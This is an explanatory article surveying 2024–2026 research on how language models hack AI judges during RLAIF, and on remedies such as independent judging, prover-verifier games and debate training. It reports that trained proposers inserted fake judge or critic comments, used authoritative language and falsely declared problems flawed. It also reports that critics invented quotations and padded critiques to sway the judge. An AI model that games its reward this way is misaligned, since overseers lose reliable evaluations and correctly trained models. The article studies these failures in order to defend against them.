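Even the unanimous panel accepted more than half of the wrong answers. These answers were neatly written but had the wrong arithmetic. They hadn't become longer or acquired a strange phrase that fools judges. When Zhou used the same method and data but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's approval rate did not rise significantly, so the judge's reward caused the inflated approval.

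A proposer's accuracy limits how far approval can exceed the truth. If A is the share of right answers, F the judge's false acceptance rate and γ its false rejection rate, then

approval rate − A = (1 − A)F − Aγ,

which can't exceed 1 − A. When the model could reason normally and was right 84% of the time, approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that case, so a small gap doesn't mean that the judge is reliable.

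Zhou cut the judge's false acceptance rate from 71.9% to 1.2% by making it commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. Telling the judge to recompute the answer had not helped, apparently because the proposed answer influenced the calculation. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself.

This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Zhou's figures imply that the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the proposer got wrong. A judge that could solve only 10% would rarely accept a wrong answer, but it would also reject most of the right ones. The method is therefore much less useful for overseeing a proposer that is better at the task than its judge.

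### Training a critic alongside the proposer

Another approach is to train the critic as well. In a *prover-verifier game*, a prover learns to write solutions that convince a verifier, and the verifier learns from labelled examples to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Some versions also train a prover to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the verifier practises on the mistakes most likely to fool it. Because the verifier needs labels, this method is limited to problems where somebody can already determine which solutions are right.

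Debate training leaves the judge unchanged and trains a critic to show the judge what it would otherwise miss. The most detailed test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), in which researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The proposer initially solved slightly fewer than the judge could, but soon solved more.

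One model played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers compared this debate training with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training that rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer. In debate and RLAIF, they used the correct answers only to measure results.

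| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and ground-truth rewards. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent, although the question's difficulty affects them all. With so few runs, a two-point advantage could easily be smaller in a repeat.

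After accuracy peaked under RLAIF, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. These later results matter more because in most real uses of RLAIF nobody has the correct answers, so developers can't tell when to stop training. They need a method that remains safe if they train for too long.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the opening example, where false acceptance rose from 5% to 50%, the MCC would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. In their experiments, the MCC fell steadily under RLAIF but held up much longer under debate.

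Under RLAIF, Alice inserted fake comments from the judge or from Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not impersonate anyone, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

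These details leave some doubt about why debate helped. Bob may have exposed mathematical errors, or his presence may mainly have made impersonation useless. A filter that removed fake comments from the judge would defend against impersonation with far fewer resources. The researchers say they don't fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents.

### When the judge is weaker

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Under RLAIF, the proposer hacked this weakened judge faster. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped more. With both, accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone.

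In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the extra reply didn't help, because Bob's critique was already enough to keep the judge reliable. A reply may help mainly when the judge can't check Bob's claims on its own.

When arguing before the weak judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed she had misread the question. Alice answered in capital letters and accused him of misconduct. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides, but neither debater had learned to argue honestly.

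The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower than without the instruction but rose to about the same peak, because right answers earned more reward. In one early solution, she wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". The researchers note that overriding an instruction is a mild test. It doesn't show that debate would remove a harmful aim learned in earlier training.

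### The critic can hack the judge too

Debate adds a second model that benefits from the judge's mistakes. In early experiments with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob, the critic, wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge during training unless developers restrict them in some such way.

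The limit also has a drawback, because a short critique can point to a wrong sum but may not have room to explain a subtle error. Even within the limit, Bob learned to complain about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. He had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward was higher when Alice lost.

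According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found more serious hacking in a similar experiment. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two results are closer than they seem, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also took over until they restricted it.

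A proposer can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose harsh critiques persuade the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 98% of wrong ones. Right answers still earn an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.02 for wrong ones. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question, so they would still favour the right one, by an average of β − γ, here 0.18. A judge that rejects nearly everything can therefore still be useful for training, but an overseer who relied on it to approve finished work would throw away most of the good work.

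Other attempts to protect the judge failed. Kenton and colleagues showed it two of Alice's solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. Alice learned to hack this version faster than she hacked ordinary RLAIF. Judges that compared patches had selected better in the committee experiments, but the patches there did not adapt to the judge. When both solutions are wrong, a forced choice still gives one of them full reward, so training always reinforces something the judge prefers. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered her peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

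A separate test suggests that Bob had more trouble persuading the judge than finding errors. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers available. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying her answers correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too hard to change.

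Hacking also spread easily to new problems. When trained on only a fifth of the training problems, a proposer rewarded for correct answers did well on those but worse on new ones. A proposer rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward on new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each kind. If so, rewarding hacking on a few problems could affect how a model behaves on many others.

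### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training did no better than ordinary RLAIF when the critic was frozen or when draws were allowed. They conclude that the critic has to learn along with the proposer, which takes more compute than training the proposer alone.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, points the other way. Instead of training, the researchers generated a large set of arguments and chose among them. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model gave every exchange a score. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), picking the best of n random draws selects the solution of rank r with probability

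(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top one is chosen 18% of the time. The researchers could simulate stronger or weaker optimisation of the proposer and the critic by changing n separately for each, without generating anything new.

They tested 28 questions from three sets. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, the same overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured. Adding an ordinary critic reduced the problem on programming and on formal mathematical proofs. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, choosing by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Replies to the critic helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

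Choosing the most effective critiques instead of random ones made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether critics need to learn, because the estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure to need a better critic.

The two results can both be right. Choosing among 50 solutions only finds weaknesses that the proposer already exploits sometimes. Over long training, the proposer can develop a new trick, such as impersonating the judge, and use it on every question. A critic can learn to counter the trick if it trains alongside the proposer, but not if it is frozen. Arcadia Alignment names this difference as a limitation of its method. Neither result is strong enough to settle the matter, since Kenton and colleagues describe their frozen-critic tests only briefly.

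*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already trained debaters, using stories that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. It measured whether judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. The 2026 experiments measure whether the proposer's own answers improve, which matters more if developers will later use the proposer without a debate.

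### Judge quality or the gap in ability

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the proposer. Engels and colleagues studied oversight games based on a similar idea, that success depends on the difference in ability between overseer and opponent. Another view is that the outcome depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Wang tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026).

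Wang trained two small proposers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of proposer and judge. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning and without seeing the correct answer. The table shows the seven combinations with the smaller proposer. The *AUC* is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. The *fooled fraction* is the rise in the false acceptance rate divided by the most it could have risen. If false acceptance rises from 20% to 60%, the fooled fraction is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5.

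| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted | Answers right | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
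| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four points in any of the 12 combinations, which is too little to distinguish from chance. With the 3B Qwen judge, even if the judge accepted every right answer, at most 27% of the answers it accepted were right by the end of training. Before training, the limit was 58%.

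The accepted mistakes were mostly ordinary. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers to check whether the judge had caused the lack of progress. The larger proposer gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance, so the short training may have been unable to teach it much. That the smaller proposer failed to improve under the judges is therefore weak evidence against them. There is stronger evidence in how far its accuracy fell, because it dropped to 2% under the weakest OLMo judge but stayed at about 32% with the reward for correct answers.

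Developers watching the training could also have mistaken the early results for learning. The proposers' accuracy on training problems rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang checked four of those 11 and found that accuracy rose mostly because the proposer's random samples had come to resemble the answer it was already most likely to give. Its most likely answers had not become detectably better.

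Judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and its final fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Size alone was a poor predictor of the fooled fraction, as the 7B and 8B judges from three families ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

In the most direct comparison, a larger size advantage over the proposer did not slow the hacking of the judge. The 3B Qwen judge was 6.3 times as large as its 0.5B proposer, and the 7B judge was 4.9 times as large as its 1.5B proposer. Yet the 3B judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 training steps, while the 7B judge took about 90. The 7B judge levelled off close to 0.5, which exaggerates the contrast, but it still took 2.6 times as long as the 3B judge to reach 0.3.

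This counts against a simple version of the gap account but doesn't establish the alternative. The correlation between the gap and the fooled fraction was −0.30, and with only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't rule out that its difference from −0.69 was due to chance. The two measures also overlap, since Wang calculates the gap from the judge's AUC and the proposer's accuracy. Each combination had only two to four runs. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction.

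Other results don't decide between the accounts either. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, which both lowered its quality and widened the gap, so faster hacking fits both accounts. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and found that proposers with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by almost the same amount. That favours the judge account, but they tested only two sizes.

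The gap may still matter once a proposer can make mistakes its judge can't understand. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the proposer, and the problems were school arithmetic. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the proposer did, so its results don't test that case.

For now, the judge account has a practical advantage, because developers can measure a judge's AUC on the proposer's own answers before training starts. In a blind test on three new judges, ranking them by AUC gave the correct order of their fooled fractions, although a random guess would do that one time in six. But a judge with a good AUC can still be unsafe to train against. The best judge in the table accepted 16% of the smaller proposer's wrong answers before training and 47% in the later stages.
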